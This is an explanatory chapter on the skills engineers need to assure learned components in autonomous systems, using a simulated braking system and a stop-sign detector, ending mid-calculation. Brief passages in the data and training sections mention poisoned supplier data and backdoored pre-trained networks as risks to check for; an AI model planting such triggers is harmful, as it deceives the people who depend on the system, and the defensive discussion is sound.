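# Knowledge, skills and behaviours for engineers who oversee machine-made decisions

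## What changes when a machine's decisions are learned instead of written?

An autonomous system is a machine that can make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one. Driverless cars, underwater survey vehicles and fruit-picking robots are examples. For a long time, engineers wrote the rules these machines used to make decisions, and other engineers could read, debate and correct those rules. In many newer systems, a training program works from examples instead. This is machine learning, and it produces a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. People are still responsible for what the whole system does. The knowledge, skills and behaviours they need depend first on what training removes from their direct control.

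*Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, distinguishes autonomous machines from automatic ones, such as a kettle that switches itself off at the boil. An autonomous machine makes the sort of choice a person would otherwise make, usually in open surroundings, with a very large range of options and real uncertainty about what is going on. One of the glossary's examples is telling a person from a lamp post.

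### Sense, understand, decide, act

The York centre began as the Assuring Autonomy International Programme (AAIP). *The Safety of Autonomy*, a paper by its researchers (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), divides an autonomous system into four functions that run in a loop. Sensing produces measurements, such as the air pressure on a barometer. Understanding infers something more abstract from them, such as altitude. The measurements and inferences together make up a world model, the system's running description of its situation. Deciding selects a course of action, and acting carries it out, which changes the surroundings and restarts the loop. These verbs are shorthand for computations, and McDermid and colleagues say that the machine lacks the grasp of context that people acquire as they grow up.

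*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) describes a self-driving car that senses its surroundings with radar, cameras and lidar (ranging by laser). Understanding means working out where the car is, what the other road users are and where they are heading. Decision software then picks a driving strategy, and the brakes, engine and steering carry it out. Understanding also covers the machine's own condition. *Defining understanding requirements*, from the ALADDIN demonstrator project, gives the example of an underwater vehicle whose rising drag may be a sign of marine growth on the hull, which drains the battery and shortens the mission.

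Machine learning can enter at any of the four points, but according to the Assuring Autonomy International Programme's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)* it mostly enters at understanding and deciding. AAIP (2018) had already described those two functions as heavily dependent on AI. This is because engineers can write down the physics of a barometer or a brake, but people can't say how they recognise a person in a grid of pixels or guess that a cyclist is about to turn, even though they do both well. Burton and colleagues note that learning suits functions that are hard to specify as "if X happens, then do Y", and developers of highly automated cars are moving those functions from the driver to the machine.

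### One pedestrian, two detectors

*Shape-based Pedestrian Detection* (Broggi, Bertozzi and colleagues, 2000) describes a pedestrian detector for ARGO, an experimental car that could steer itself. The paper defines a pedestrian as a shape with mainly vertical edges, strong symmetry about a vertical axis, a certain size and proportion, and usually a certain place in the picture. The program works through that definition in order. It shrinks the camera image, extracts the edges, uses a second camera to remove the distant background, and looks for columns of high vertical symmetry. Cars are symmetrical too, but they have many horizontal edges and people mostly don't, so the program lowers a candidate's score for horizontal edges. It rejects patches that are too uniform and draws a box round each remaining candidate. Then it looks for a head and shoulders by matching a stencil at three sizes,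 and checks the box against limits on height, width and proportion.

An engineer can read each of those steps and trace a mistake through them. In one test image, the program correctly found strong vertical symmetry but then discarded the candidate because the patch scored too low on entropy, the program's measure of variety, so the team could name the rule at fault. Even this program depended partly on data, since Broggi and colleagues tuned several coefficients by experiment and drew the stencil from many sample silhouettes. But anyone can look at the stencil and point out what is missing, such as a hat.

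Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, take on the same job by training. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. Ordinary written code watches the radar and calculates the time to collision with whatever lies ahead. When that time falls below four seconds, the code passes the latest camera image to a neural network, a program whose output depends on millions of numerical weights. Training adjusts those weights automatically until the network's outputs fit a set of labelled examples. (At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, four seconds is about 78 metres of road, and most of the performance requirements run out to 80 metres.)

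SMIRK learns what a pedestrian looks like from images, and no line of its code describes one. Its requirements limit how often it can be wrong. It must be 93% accurate within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and, in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, miss no more than one of the five. The team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios from eight human figures, varying each figure's speed, direction and distance. They wrote requirements for the images much as an earlier team would have written them for the code. The images had to show an upright pedestrian from every angle the car's sensors could capture, at distances from 10 to 100 metres, sometimes partly hidden. The label box around each person could be no more than 10% too large.

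Engineers can still review a good deal. They can read the code around the network, including a rule engine that makes common-sense checks, such as whether a detected pedestrian is in mid-air. They can read the data specification, look at the images, check the labels, and question the training settings and test results. Borg's team held two formal inspections, one on the system requirements and one on the data specification. An engineer can also open the file of weights, but the numbers in it do not correspond to heads, symmetry or anything else a reviewer could dispute.

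These two papers don't show which detector is better, because Broggi and colleagues report no error rate and SMIRK has never been tested on a real street. Burton and colleagues say that trained networks, given enough data, can classify pedestrians and vehicles more accurately than people can, which is why developers accept the losses that come with them.

### What the engineer loses

When a machine's decisions are learned, engineers first lose a complete specification, although their specifications were never quite complete. Burton and colleagues call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification states the "semantic gap". SMIRK, an emergency braking system, is a stark example. Emergency braking is surely meant to protect anyone in the road, but SMIRK's specification covers only upright pedestrians, and Borg and colleagues state that they did not design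 it for people sitting or lying down. Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes: surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe in full, systems are too complex to predict, and machines now make decisions that used to rest on human interpretation and ethical judgement.

This gap is older than machine learning, since ARGO's rules also assumed a standing figure. According to Burton and colleagues, learning moves the difficulty. The developer no longer has to write down what a pedestrian is, but has to show that the trained network's behaviour matches what everyone meant. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a plain-language guide from a British government defence laboratory, explains that the training data partly express the requirements. They do so imprecisely, and they can introduce patterns that nobody asked for, such as discrimination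 by gender or ethnicity.

Learning a behaviour from data also removes the line of code behind it. Dstl explains that in traditional software, engineers break a broad requirement into narrower ones and can trace each of them to the code that meets it. They can't do this for a learned component. Burton and colleagues show the consequence with two video frames that look identical to a person. In their illustrative figures, a network gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in the first frame, but in the next gives it 26%, and a 67% probability of being a road sign. If ARGO's detector changed its answer like this, an engineer would compare the two frames step by step until they found the threshold that separated them. The engineer can compare a network's intermediate numbers too, but those numbers have no agreed meaning.

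When a learned component fails a test, it can be hard to know what to change, which Dstl counts as a significant difference from traditional software. Suppose SMIRK's network missed the child among the eight figures. Borg's team trained the network on three adult figures and kept the child for the final check, so they could reasonably suspect a lack of examples, but wrong labels or the figure's small size in the image might also be the cause. The obvious remedy is to add children to the training data and train again. But that can shift weights throughout the network, so its behaviour towards a man in a suit at 60 metres may change too, and the team needs to repeat every earlier test. They also need new child images for an independent check, because the original ones have now influenced the training.

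Written rules have this problem too. Loosening ARGO's size limits would let in some objects that are not people. But an engineer can at least see which rules a change affects.

### Where the system may work, and why anyone should believe it

Nobody can list every situation a system might meet, so engineers define its operating domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed and approved to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately small: a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, clear daylight with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a steady pace below 15 km/h. A real car would leave such a domain within minutes. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires an argument about safety outside the domain as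 well as inside it, covering both planned handovers to a human operator and unplanned excursions.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. It often occurs when a system leaves its operating domain, but it can also occur inside that domain. For example, SMIRK's operating domain includes children but its training data does not, so a child on the road is a shift within the approved conditions. Shift can also be gradual. Burton and colleagues expect city streets to change as new kinds of vehicle appear and people adapt their behaviour to automated cars. SMIRK uses a second trained network, an anomaly detector, to flag images unlike the training data so that the car does not brake for them. Dstl warns that deciding whether an input is close enough to the training data is not always easy.

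Assurance is the work of producing justified confidence, though not a guarantee, that a system has a required property, such as safety. The result is usually a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Dstl advises people building a safety case to look for evidence against the system too, and to doubt their search if they find none. Even with SMIRK's setting limited to an empty road, its safety case draws on 34 separate documents, data sets and test records.

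York researchers differ in tone about how much of established safety practice still applies. McDermid and colleagues hold that established safety principles remain valid for autonomous systems but need supplementing. Osborne and Nicholson, in *Skills for Assuring the Safe Adoption of Emerging Technology*, write that for robotics and machine learning the existing safety standards are "no longer relevant". Osborne co-wrote both papers, and the two claims may be compatible, since principles can remain valid when the standards that apply them no longer are. SMIRK supports the milder claim. Its team held a conventional hazard workshop before the main development work and used an inspection method from 1976 to check two documents, one of which was a specification for pictures. But SMIRK is one small project in a simulator, and a crowded street could test the old methods much more severely.

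### What "competent" means

Osborne and Nicholson distinguish competence from competency, which everyday English treats as one word, following two British bodies, the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the Health and Safety Executive. Competence is the ability to carry out responsibilities to a recognised standard on a regular basis, such as being fit to sign off SMIRK's training data month after month. A competency is one specific piece of knowledge, skill or personal quality that contributes to competence, such as being able to spot a badly drawn label box. They add that a team's competence is more than the sum of its members', because safety work depends on how people deal with one another.

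British training schemes divide what a job requires into knowledge, skills and behaviours. *What is an occupational standard?*, published by Skills England, which approves these standards, defines knowledge as the information and know-how a person needs for the duties of a job, skills as the practical application of that knowledge, and behaviours as the mindsets and approaches the job requires, which people can learn. An engineer working on the pedestrian detector needs knowledge to understand why test images must stay out of training, and skill to assemble a test set that probes the detector's likely weak spots. The engineer also needs the behaviour of reporting problems, such as the missed child, even a week before release when everyone would rather not hear about them.

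The definition of competence refers to a "recognised standard". Older frameworks for safety-related software supplied one, but Osborne and Nicholson say much more research is needed before they can confidently recommend what competence looks like for learned components. They also report that AAIP asked its demonstrator projects, teams working on real applications, to list the knowledge, skills and behaviours their work required every quarter, and that most could not do it, even with help.

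### A learned product and delegated engineering

Discussions of AI and engineering often confuse two changes that are happening at once. In the first, described so far, the product contains a learned component. People build SMIRK, and a network inside it classifies what the camera picks up. In the second, engineers delegate the building itself to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps with limited human direction. An agent could write ARGO's detector today. The result would be ordinary code with readable rules for symmetry and size, and an engineer could still trace what each line does. But it would be uncertain whether any person had read the code, and whether its rules were the ones the car's owner wanted.

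*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that build, defend and test software, leaves that last question to people. It argues that any automatic check compares software with a stated property, so no such check can reveal that the statement itself permits the harm. Only the owner of the requirement can settle that, and a person or an organisation remains accountable. The paper offers this as a design argument, not as a finding about human abilities. An engineer can also face both changes in one project, when an agent writes the code that trains a network.

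### Who decides what

Hawkins and colleagues wrote their guidance for developers, safety engineers and assessors. More groups are involved once a system is in service. Osborne and Nicholson say that developers, safety professionals and regulators still have to settle how to divide the work, so the table gives a provisional division, using emergency braking as the example.

| Role | What this person decides |
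|---|---|
| Developer | Which data to collect, which model to train, and which written checks to put around it |
| Safety engineer | Which hazards matter, and what evidence would show that they are under control |
| Assessor | Whether the safety case stands up to someone who did not write it |
| Operator | Whether to rely on the system at this moment, and when to step in |
| Maintainer | Whether a new camera or a retrained network makes the old evidence invalid |
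| Manager | Who is fit for each job, how much time testing gets, and whether to release |
| Regulator | Whether the system may go into use, and on what conditions |
| Investigator | Which function failed in an accident, why, and what ought to change |

An overseer is someone who is responsible for checking a machine's decisions and can correct or stop them. This is usually the operator, but being called the operator doesn't give someone that ability. Borg and colleagues examined two ways in which SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, could cause harm. The driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian, but has no chance to counteract it if it brakes hard for a pedestrian who is not there.

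## What did competence in safety-related software mean before machine learning?

Long before anyone trained a pedestrian detector, engineers who wrote software for dangerous machinery had a recognised standard to meet. It grew out of the way software fails. Software doesn't wear out like a relay, whose failure rate engineers can measure. If a program does the wrong thing, someone specified, designed or wrote it wrongly, and it will do the same thing whenever the same conditions return. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and they fix it by changing the design or the way people work.

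The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, issued the guidance *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) with two professional bodies. Its examples of safety-related systems include traffic lights, engine management, emergency shutdown on offshore gas platforms and fly-by-wire flight controls. HSE says that programmable electronics improved how these systems worked but made them harder to design, so keeping risk low came to depend critically on the competence of individuals and teams. According to Osborne and Nicholson, the arrival of control and indication software in the 1990s forced the industry to rethink what counted as good practice.

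### A process in place of a measurement

That rethinking produced several standards. The most general is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electrical, electronic or programmable system working correctly. Engineers analyse the hazards, decide which safety functions the equipment needs, and give each function a safety integrity level, a target for how rarely it may fail dangerously. In IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, the strictest target a team may set for a single system in continuous use is one dangerous failure per billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

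Nobody can test a program for that long, and IEC accepts that engineers generally can't put a probability on systematic failures. Instead, a team may claim to have reached the target if it has met every requirement in the standard. IEC's committees based the requirements for avoiding systematic faults on industrial experience and judgement. The standard therefore uses a prescribed process in place of measurement, and how well that process works depends on the people who carry it out.

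Regulators similarly relied on people. Osborne and Nicholson cite Downer's 2010 study of the US aviation regulator, which could not hire and keep experts who understood the newest technology. Downer found that the regulator quietly assessed the people who built aircraft instead of the aircraft themselves.

The first edition of IEC 61508 recommended in general terms that everyone involved, including managers, have training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications suited to their duties. *Briefing*, an article about the second edition in the trade magazine Process Engineering, explains that competence had been a binding requirement only for functional safety assessment. The second edition, published in 2010, extended that requirement to every activity. But *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* (Generowicz, 2013) points out that the standard does not specify how to define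 or assess competence.

### Twelve units and three grades

In 1999 the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), together with HSE and the British Computer Society, published competence criteria for people who work on safety-related systems. It made minor revisions in 2007. Generowicz, an Australian consultant, lists the twelve units, which include hazard analysis, software, procurement, maintenance, independent assessment and corporate management. The software unit has seven tasks: interpreting the safety requirements, turning them into a design, analysing the design, coding, analysing the code, specifying tests and running them. It also has four attributes: knowledge of software safety regulations and standards, knowledge of the application domain, team working, and openness.

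The IET graded people mainly by how much supervision they needed:

- A supervised practitioner knows enough to do the work without placing an excessive burden on whoever checks it, and may never have worked on a safety project before.
- A practitioner has enough demonstrated experience to work without detailed supervision.
- An expert can take overall responsibility, knows why engineers do things in certain ways and how earlier systems failed, and can work in novel situations.

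Each task has its own test at each grade. For the management task of defining the scope of a safety project, for example, a supervised practitioner has to describe what information the project needs and how to get it. A practitioner or an expert has to produce design documents, working notes or minutes that show how people collected that information on real projects.

Generowicz favours evidence from the workplace because exams can test only part of competence, such as whether someone can calculate a failure probability. They can't practicably test whether someone writes robust software, inspects it well, draws complete requirements out of a client or judges how a change will affect safety. At Generowicz's firm, which adopted the criteria in 2004, engineers first assess themselves and a trained assessor then checks their evidence. Anyone working under supervision may not approve documents.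 Generowicz reports that the criteria work well in practice, but gives no figures on whether engineers assessed this way make fewer mistakes.

*Competence Criteria for Safety Practitioners*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, calls the scheme's three grades unworkable. Using an imaginary technique called "flobbing", it argues that doing the technique, teaching it, buying it as an informed customer and reviewing someone else's work are separate competencies, which people acquire and demonstrate separately. In 2016 the IET published a fuller, 138-page version of the scheme, its *Code of Practice*. *Competence Guidelines*, from the 61508 Association, an industry group that supports users of the standard, reports that many people found the code daunting.

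### Knowing one's limits

HSE treats competence as much more than technical training. It includes attitude and behaviour, especially recognising one's own limitations and being willing to point them out. HSE also warns that competence may transfer poorly between jobs that look alike. Someone competent to write engine-management software for cars may not know how computer-controlled suspension fails or what hazards it creates, and HSE does not consider them fully competent to write suspension software until they do.

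Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Volume 2 Element 6* (2023), defence organisations should identify the skills, knowledge, experience and behaviours (SKEB) that each safety role needs. This list adds experience to the three-part description used in British training. Anyone who controls a defence activity must specify the level of safety competence the people involved need. When setting that level, the organisation should consider the working environment, the law, the possible consequences of non-compliance, and whether changes in the work require new competence. The rules cover all military and civilian defence activities but do not list software skills.

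The Ministry of Defence also wants organisations to support their reviews of safety training, where appropriate, with a training needs analysis. This method derives what people must be taught from the tasks they will have to perform, and it works when someone can describe those tasks.

### The case that the old frameworks no longer fit

Osborne and Nicholson, apparently writing around 2022, argue that existing frameworks for managing safety competence are "not fit for purpose" for the skills that emerging technology will demand. They say that since the 1990s, engineers have learned to assure safety by showing that they complied with a standard. If no suitable standard exists, engineers must decide and justify for themselves what good practice looks like, which takes critical thinking and the ability to devise alternatives and judge between them. They saw no sign that professional institutions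 were revising their frameworks to include these skills.

The paper reviews 42 documents, including white papers, academic papers and university prospectuses, and finds material relevant to safe adoption in 20. Most of that material describes problems without solving them. The paper doesn't explain how the 42 were chosen or how relevance was judged, so the count is a rough indication at best.

It is more telling that most demonstrator projects failed to list the knowledge, skills and behaviours their work required. Osborne and Nicholson conclude from this that development organisations currently lack the ability to identify such needs and require new methods of training needs analysis. Another possible explanation is that deriving training needs is a specialism in itself, which a robotics team might do badly for any technology. The paper doesn't give the number of projects or an example of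 a failed answer, so there is no way to tell from it which explanation is right.

Osborne and Nicholson also reviewed university prospectuses from the UK, Europe and North America. They found only two institutions that taught the safety of technologies such as robotics and autonomous systems beyond an introductory level. At the University of Hertfordshire, health and safety and risk assessment made up one seventh of one module, which may not have been compulsory. York had a ten-credit module on assuring robots and autonomous systems that use machine learning, and planned to double it, but could take only twenty students a year. Both researchers worked at York, and prospectuses give limited detail about what lecturers teach. Even if they missed several courses, there was clearly little teaching available.

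The paper also discusses skills going out of date. It cites estimates that a skill has a "half-life" of about five years, or two and a half for technical skills, and on that basis asks whether engineers should have to renew the title of Chartered Engineer every five years. The estimates are weak support for such a specific proposal, since the paper takes them from research that another paper cites.

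Osborne and Nicholson propose a metamodel, a diagram from which an organisation can build its own competence framework. The organisation starts with its tasks and uses them to define competence criteria. It then records who meets the criteria, checks that they still do, and allocates the tasks accordingly. The organisation can compare the framework with its current workforce to find gaps, and training providers can use it to plan courses. But someone must fill in the details for each new technology. The researchers call the model illustrative and say it still needs extending and validating.

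They based the metamodel on two IET codes, one of which is the code of practice for safety competence. They call existing frameworks unfit but keep much of the IET's structure, including tasks, criteria, assessment and allocation. The existing frameworks don't cover what a competent person must know and do when the component is machine-learned.

### Replacing the old practice or adding to it

McDermid and colleagues propose adding to established safety practice rather than replacing it, though their paper neither cites the discussion paper nor replies to it directly. Engineers would still have to look for any single fault that could make the whole system fail, for example. The York method for autonomous systems follows the life cycle in the aviation standard ARP 4754A, one of the standards that Osborne and Nicholson associate with the older, compliance-based approach. It adds separate steps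 for the learned components and joins the safety case for those components to a conventional one.

McDermid and colleagues note that London's Docklands Light Railway has long run trains autonomously, and that railways of this kind have good safety records. On these railways, barriers keep people off the track and signals control the traffic. They attribute the new difficulty to open surroundings, goals that nobody can fully state, and machine learning. They acknowledge that their method does not determine how much evidence a safety case needs, and that the long-established model of how faults lead to failures needs reconsidering.

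Their paper is about methods and says little about the people who use them, so it can be right even if the competence frameworks are still out of date. When methods are added to an old process, someone also has to add the competencies they require to the frameworks.

### What newer standards ask of people

Standards bodies have mostly chosen to extend existing practice. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, classifies AI technologies by how far existing safety standards can cover them. An annex explains how the software part of IEC 61508 applies to AI. The report has clauses on transparency, test coverage, changing environments and fault models, but none on the competence of people.

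ISO and IEC are following it with a specification, TS 22440. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. The notice lists terminology, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, but doesn't mention competence. ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of part 3, which contains worked examples, in April 2026. The British standards body BSI says the project exists because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover safety-critical systems that use AI, which is a milder version of Osborne and Nicholson's complaint.

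ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, builds on the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262. Its clause on managing AI safety has headings for a life cycle, iterative development and the documents a team must produce, but no separate heading for people's competence. In March 2026 ISO registered a preliminary project for part 2 of a fuller series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*.

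The IET, which published the older competence criteria, has also published *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). This guidance organises the subject into ten "pillars of assurance", including data, algorithmic behaviour and human factors, but competence is not one of them. The security chapter has a short section on competence and access control, and the human factors chapter has another on bringing in new engineering disciplines. The IET describes its advice as a complement to standards such as IEC 61508 and warns that following it may not be enough to comply with the law.

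The clearest change on competence is in IEC 61508 itself. IEC (2026) lists "more detailed requirements on competence of people" among the main changes in the third edition of part 1, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026. The list of changes in the 2025 draft had no such item. The newer list does not tie the requirements to AI, and the same edition limits its coverage of AI. In the IEC draft, the standard applies to software in the class of AI technology closest to conventional software. It applies to the next class only in combination with TS 22440, and the scope provides no way to apply the standard to software in the third class.

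### Which competencies carry over

None of these sources measures which competencies still apply with machine learning, so the table gives a provisional answer. It applies the seven tasks in the IET's software unit to SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system with a learned pedestrian detector.

| Task in the IET's software unit | What becomes of it for a learned detector |
|---|---|
| Interpret the safety requirements | Carries over, but is harder, because the training images also express what the system should do |
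| Turn requirements into a design | Widens to include a specification for data, such as which people must appear and at what distances |
| Analyse the design | Carries over for the structure around the network, such as its rule-based checks |
| Write the code | Carries over for ordinary code, while collecting, labelling and training are new work |
| Analyse the code | Does not carry over to the network's weights |
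| Specify the tests | Needs more statistics, because the requirement is an error rate across many images |
| Run the tests | Carries over, with new care to keep test images out of training and to repeat tests after retraining |

The most serious loss is the ability to analyse the code, because the older process relied on tracing each requirement to the lines that met it. Engineers need other grounds for confidence, most of which come from data and testing.

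Three of the four attributes still apply. Team working and openness matter as much as before, and domain knowledge probably matters more, because an engineer has to know roads to notice that the training images contain no children. Engineers still need to know the standards, but they will have to update that knowledge often while committees are rewriting them.

The IET's grades are harder to carry over because they depend on experience. By HSE's reasoning about engines and suspensions, a veteran of conventional braking software is not yet fully competent to work on a learned detector. HSE also warns that new technology can leave competent people unaware of their limitations. Under the IET's definitions, the veteran might have to start again as a supervised practitioner. The supervisor would need demonstrated experience of learned components. An expert would also need to know how such systems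 have failed, but there are far fewer past projects to learn from.

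## What must an engineer know to judge whether a learned component is safe enough?

Nobody can review a network's weights line by line, so an engineer judging the network needs other evidence and a way to organise it. The University of York's method for this is AMLAS, the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made diagram of claims and evidence with the details of their project. The six completed diagrams make up the component's safety case. Borg's team used AMLAS for SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

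The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional network, publishes objectives rather than a procedure. SCSC (2022) lists what a team should be able to show about a learned component and the system around it, with examples of how to show it. According to the document, the objectives are based more on theory than on practice. The club has since published a fourth version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024).

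Both methods describe tasks, but SCSC deliberately leaves staff competence to the employer, and Paterson and colleagues hardly mention it beyond training for the people who label images. The knowledge needed at each stage is therefore inferred from the tasks. The mistakes that someone trained only on coded software is likely to make at each stage are also inferred, and nobody has counted them.

### Setting the scope

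Paterson and colleagues illustrate AMLAS with an imagined stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. In the first stage, the engineer writes a description that doesn't yet mention machine learning. It states what the component is for, which system it belongs to, where that system will operate and which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet.

The team first decides how many missed stop signs it would tolerate per 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver, and then estimates how many stop signs the car will meet in that distance. As an invented example, if a car meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and the team accepts one miss per 20,000 miles, the car may miss at most one sign in 1,000.

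The camera takes many frames of each sign, so the team also needs to know the frame rate, how the decision software combines frames, and how much road the car needs to stop gently. Paterson and colleagues set three requirements. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames where one is within 80 metres. False detections must occur in fewer than 1% of frames. The detector must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

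These figures are easy to misread. At 45 mph and ten frames a second, the camera takes about 40 frames over the last 80 metres, so missing 5% means missing two, which hardly matters if they are scattered. But if the 95% applies to frames pooled across all signs, a detector could meet it while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. A false-detection rate of 1% could mean six false detections a minute, which is tolerable only if the decision software waits until several frames show the same sign.

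The percentage is safe only in combination with the rest of the car, so the engineer has to understand the hazards, the brakes and the software downstream. Someone used to coded software will probably overlook this, take the percentage as the safety requirement and start testing against it. Outside engineering, the judgement can be even harder. Paterson and colleagues describe a team applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as an unsafe treatment and how the program's output could lead to one.

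### Turning road requirements into image requirements

The second stage translates the requirements into quantities that a team can calculate from images. AMLAS requires at least two kinds, performance and robustness.

The performance requirement in the stop-sign example is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports. Average precision summarises how high precision stays as recall rises, and mean average precision averages this score across object types. A report counts as correct only if its box overlaps the true box enough. Engineers measure overlap as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so a box of the right size that sits a third of its width to one side scores only 0.5.

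This single score combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes, so a gain in one can hide a loss in another. It also does not measure distance in metres. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect the team to show that a detector with the required score also meets the three road requirements, which means calculating real distances from the images. An engineer used to hand-coded software may skip this step, because a narrower requirement for such software usually describes the same behaviour in more detail, whereas the detector's score measures a different quantity from the road requirements.

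Some errors are also more dangerous than others, but a plain accuracy score counts them all equally. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop that Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues organised, points out that mistaking a give-way sign for a stop sign may be far less serious than mistaking it for a 30 mph sign.

To meet the robustness requirement, the score must remain acceptable as conditions vary. The example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of background light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, though some can't occur together. Choosing the list takes more knowledge of roads and weather than of networks, and the team has to justify anything it leaves out.

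### Building the data sets

In the third stage, the engineer writes requirements for the data and explains why data that met them would be good enough. The team then assembles three data sets. Developers train with the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. They don't use the verification data until they think a model is ready for release. A log records where the images came from and what the team did to them.

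Paterson and colleagues ask for four properties, and their imagined project runs into trouble with each:

- **Relevance.** The images should resemble what the car will meet. These came from Germany and from a different camera, so the team has to remove signs that UK roads don't use and show that the cameras are comparable.
- **Accuracy.** Each label box should contain the whole sign, even the part behind a branch. The team trains its labellers and checks random samples of their work.
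- **Balance.** Each type of sign should appear often enough. Some wildlife warnings are rare, so the team merges them into one class, and it discards surplus speed-limit signs.
- **Completeness.** The images should cover the combinations of conditions in the robustness requirement. Heavy rain is scarce, so the team adds synthetic images.

These remedies have drawbacks. After the merger, the detector can't tell one animal warning from another. Synthetic rain helps only to the extent that it resembles real rain as the car's own camera records it. Even removing the German signs is debatable, because SCSC suggests that a detector of British signs may become more robust if its training includes Continental and worldwide ones. Both approaches could be right if foreign signs help in training while the verification data still match UK roads, but a team would have to test this.

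Competence with data mostly means looking for problems before training starts. SCSC recommends plotting the features of the data and searching for outliers and rare groups. Labellers may disagree over whether a person walking beside a bicycle is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Data from an outside supplier may use a word such as "speed" in a different sense, or contain a few malicious examples planted to create a hidden trigger. The code that fills gaps and rescales values can also introduce errors, but conventional software checks work well on it.

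Training images are closer to source code than to ordinary input, because changing them changes what the component does. They therefore need version control and review, although their volume can make the usual tools hard to use. An engineer trained only on hand-coded software is likely to apply these controls to the training script but not to the images.

### Training and choosing a model

The fourth stage produces a model and a log of the reasons for each design decision, such as the choice of network type and training settings. The team in the example picks YOLO, a widely used object detector, and starts from weights that another team trained for an autonomous truck. Reusing the weights saves computing, but the team has to argue that the truck's roads were similar enough. SCSC warns that a pre-trained network may also contain a backdoor (a harmful response to a rare trigger) that ordinary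 tests are unlikely to reveal.

Several faults at this stage have no close counterpart in coded software. In overfitting, the network fits the particular training examples instead of the general pattern. In data leakage, information from the test set gets into training, for example when frames from one drive end up in both sets. A network can also depend on a shortcut, such as a background that happens to accompany stop signs in the training images but not on the road. Overfitting usually shows up as a poor score on images kept out of training, but leakage and shortcuts can produce excellent test scores.

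Ordinary bugs are also harder to notice in training code. SCSC explains that incorrect code can appear to work because training involves chance and success is statistical. A serious bug may lower a network's score from 0.94 to 0.91 instead of producing the visibly wrong results a programmer would expect.

Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data usually give different networks. The team ends up with many networks that meet the requirements, and has to choose between those that miss fewer signs and those that report fewer false ones. The best test score is also partly due to luck. If twenty models each had a true accuracy of 95%, with unrelated errors, the best of them would typically score about 96.3% on a test of 1,000 images. This is one reason to keep the verification data from the developers.

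### Verifying the model

The fifth stage produces results on the verification data and an argument that the data were hard and realistic enough. Paterson and colleagues insist that this work be independent of development. Verification data need not be balanced. The team looks for failures, using pictures that combine fog, poor light and a half-hidden sign, and cases that human drivers or earlier systems have failed on. SCSC also suggests testing the opposite of the requirement, such as giving a pedestrian detector images known to contain no pedestrians.

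Testers of conventional software judge whether they have tested enough by the share of the code's statements or branches that their tests have run. That measure is nearly useless for a neural network, because a typical network performs the same calculations on every image, so a single image can exercise almost all the code. Researchers have proposed measuring which of a network's internal units respond during testing, but SCSC doesn't consider this equivalent to the older measures. SCSC also suggests that tests cover combinations of conditions such as weather, road type and traffic.

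Mathematical proof can sometimes help. In the example, the team uses a tool called DeepCert to prove how much simulated fog it can add to each verification image before the network might change its answer. The proof covers only those images and that model of fog. Paterson and colleagues say that such methods can't yet handle networks as large as many used in industry, and that a guarantee about small pixel changes may mean little on a real road.

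Testing a detector on deliberately hard images shows where it fails, but not how often it will fail in use, because such scenes are much rarer on the road than in the test. To estimate that rate, the team needs a second test on approaches to stop signs, sampled at random from the conditions of use.

### How many trials without a failure are enough?

The earlier target was no more than one missed sign in 1,000. A trial is one approach to one stop sign, and the detector fails if it doesn't report the sign in time for the car to stop. If the true chance of failure is p, the chance that the detector succeeds on one approach is 1 − p. If the approaches are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances for another, the chance that it succeeds on all n approaches is (1 − p)^n.

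Now suppose that the detector is just bad enough to reject, with p = 0.001. The team wants such a detector to have only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure:

(1 − 0.001)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives:

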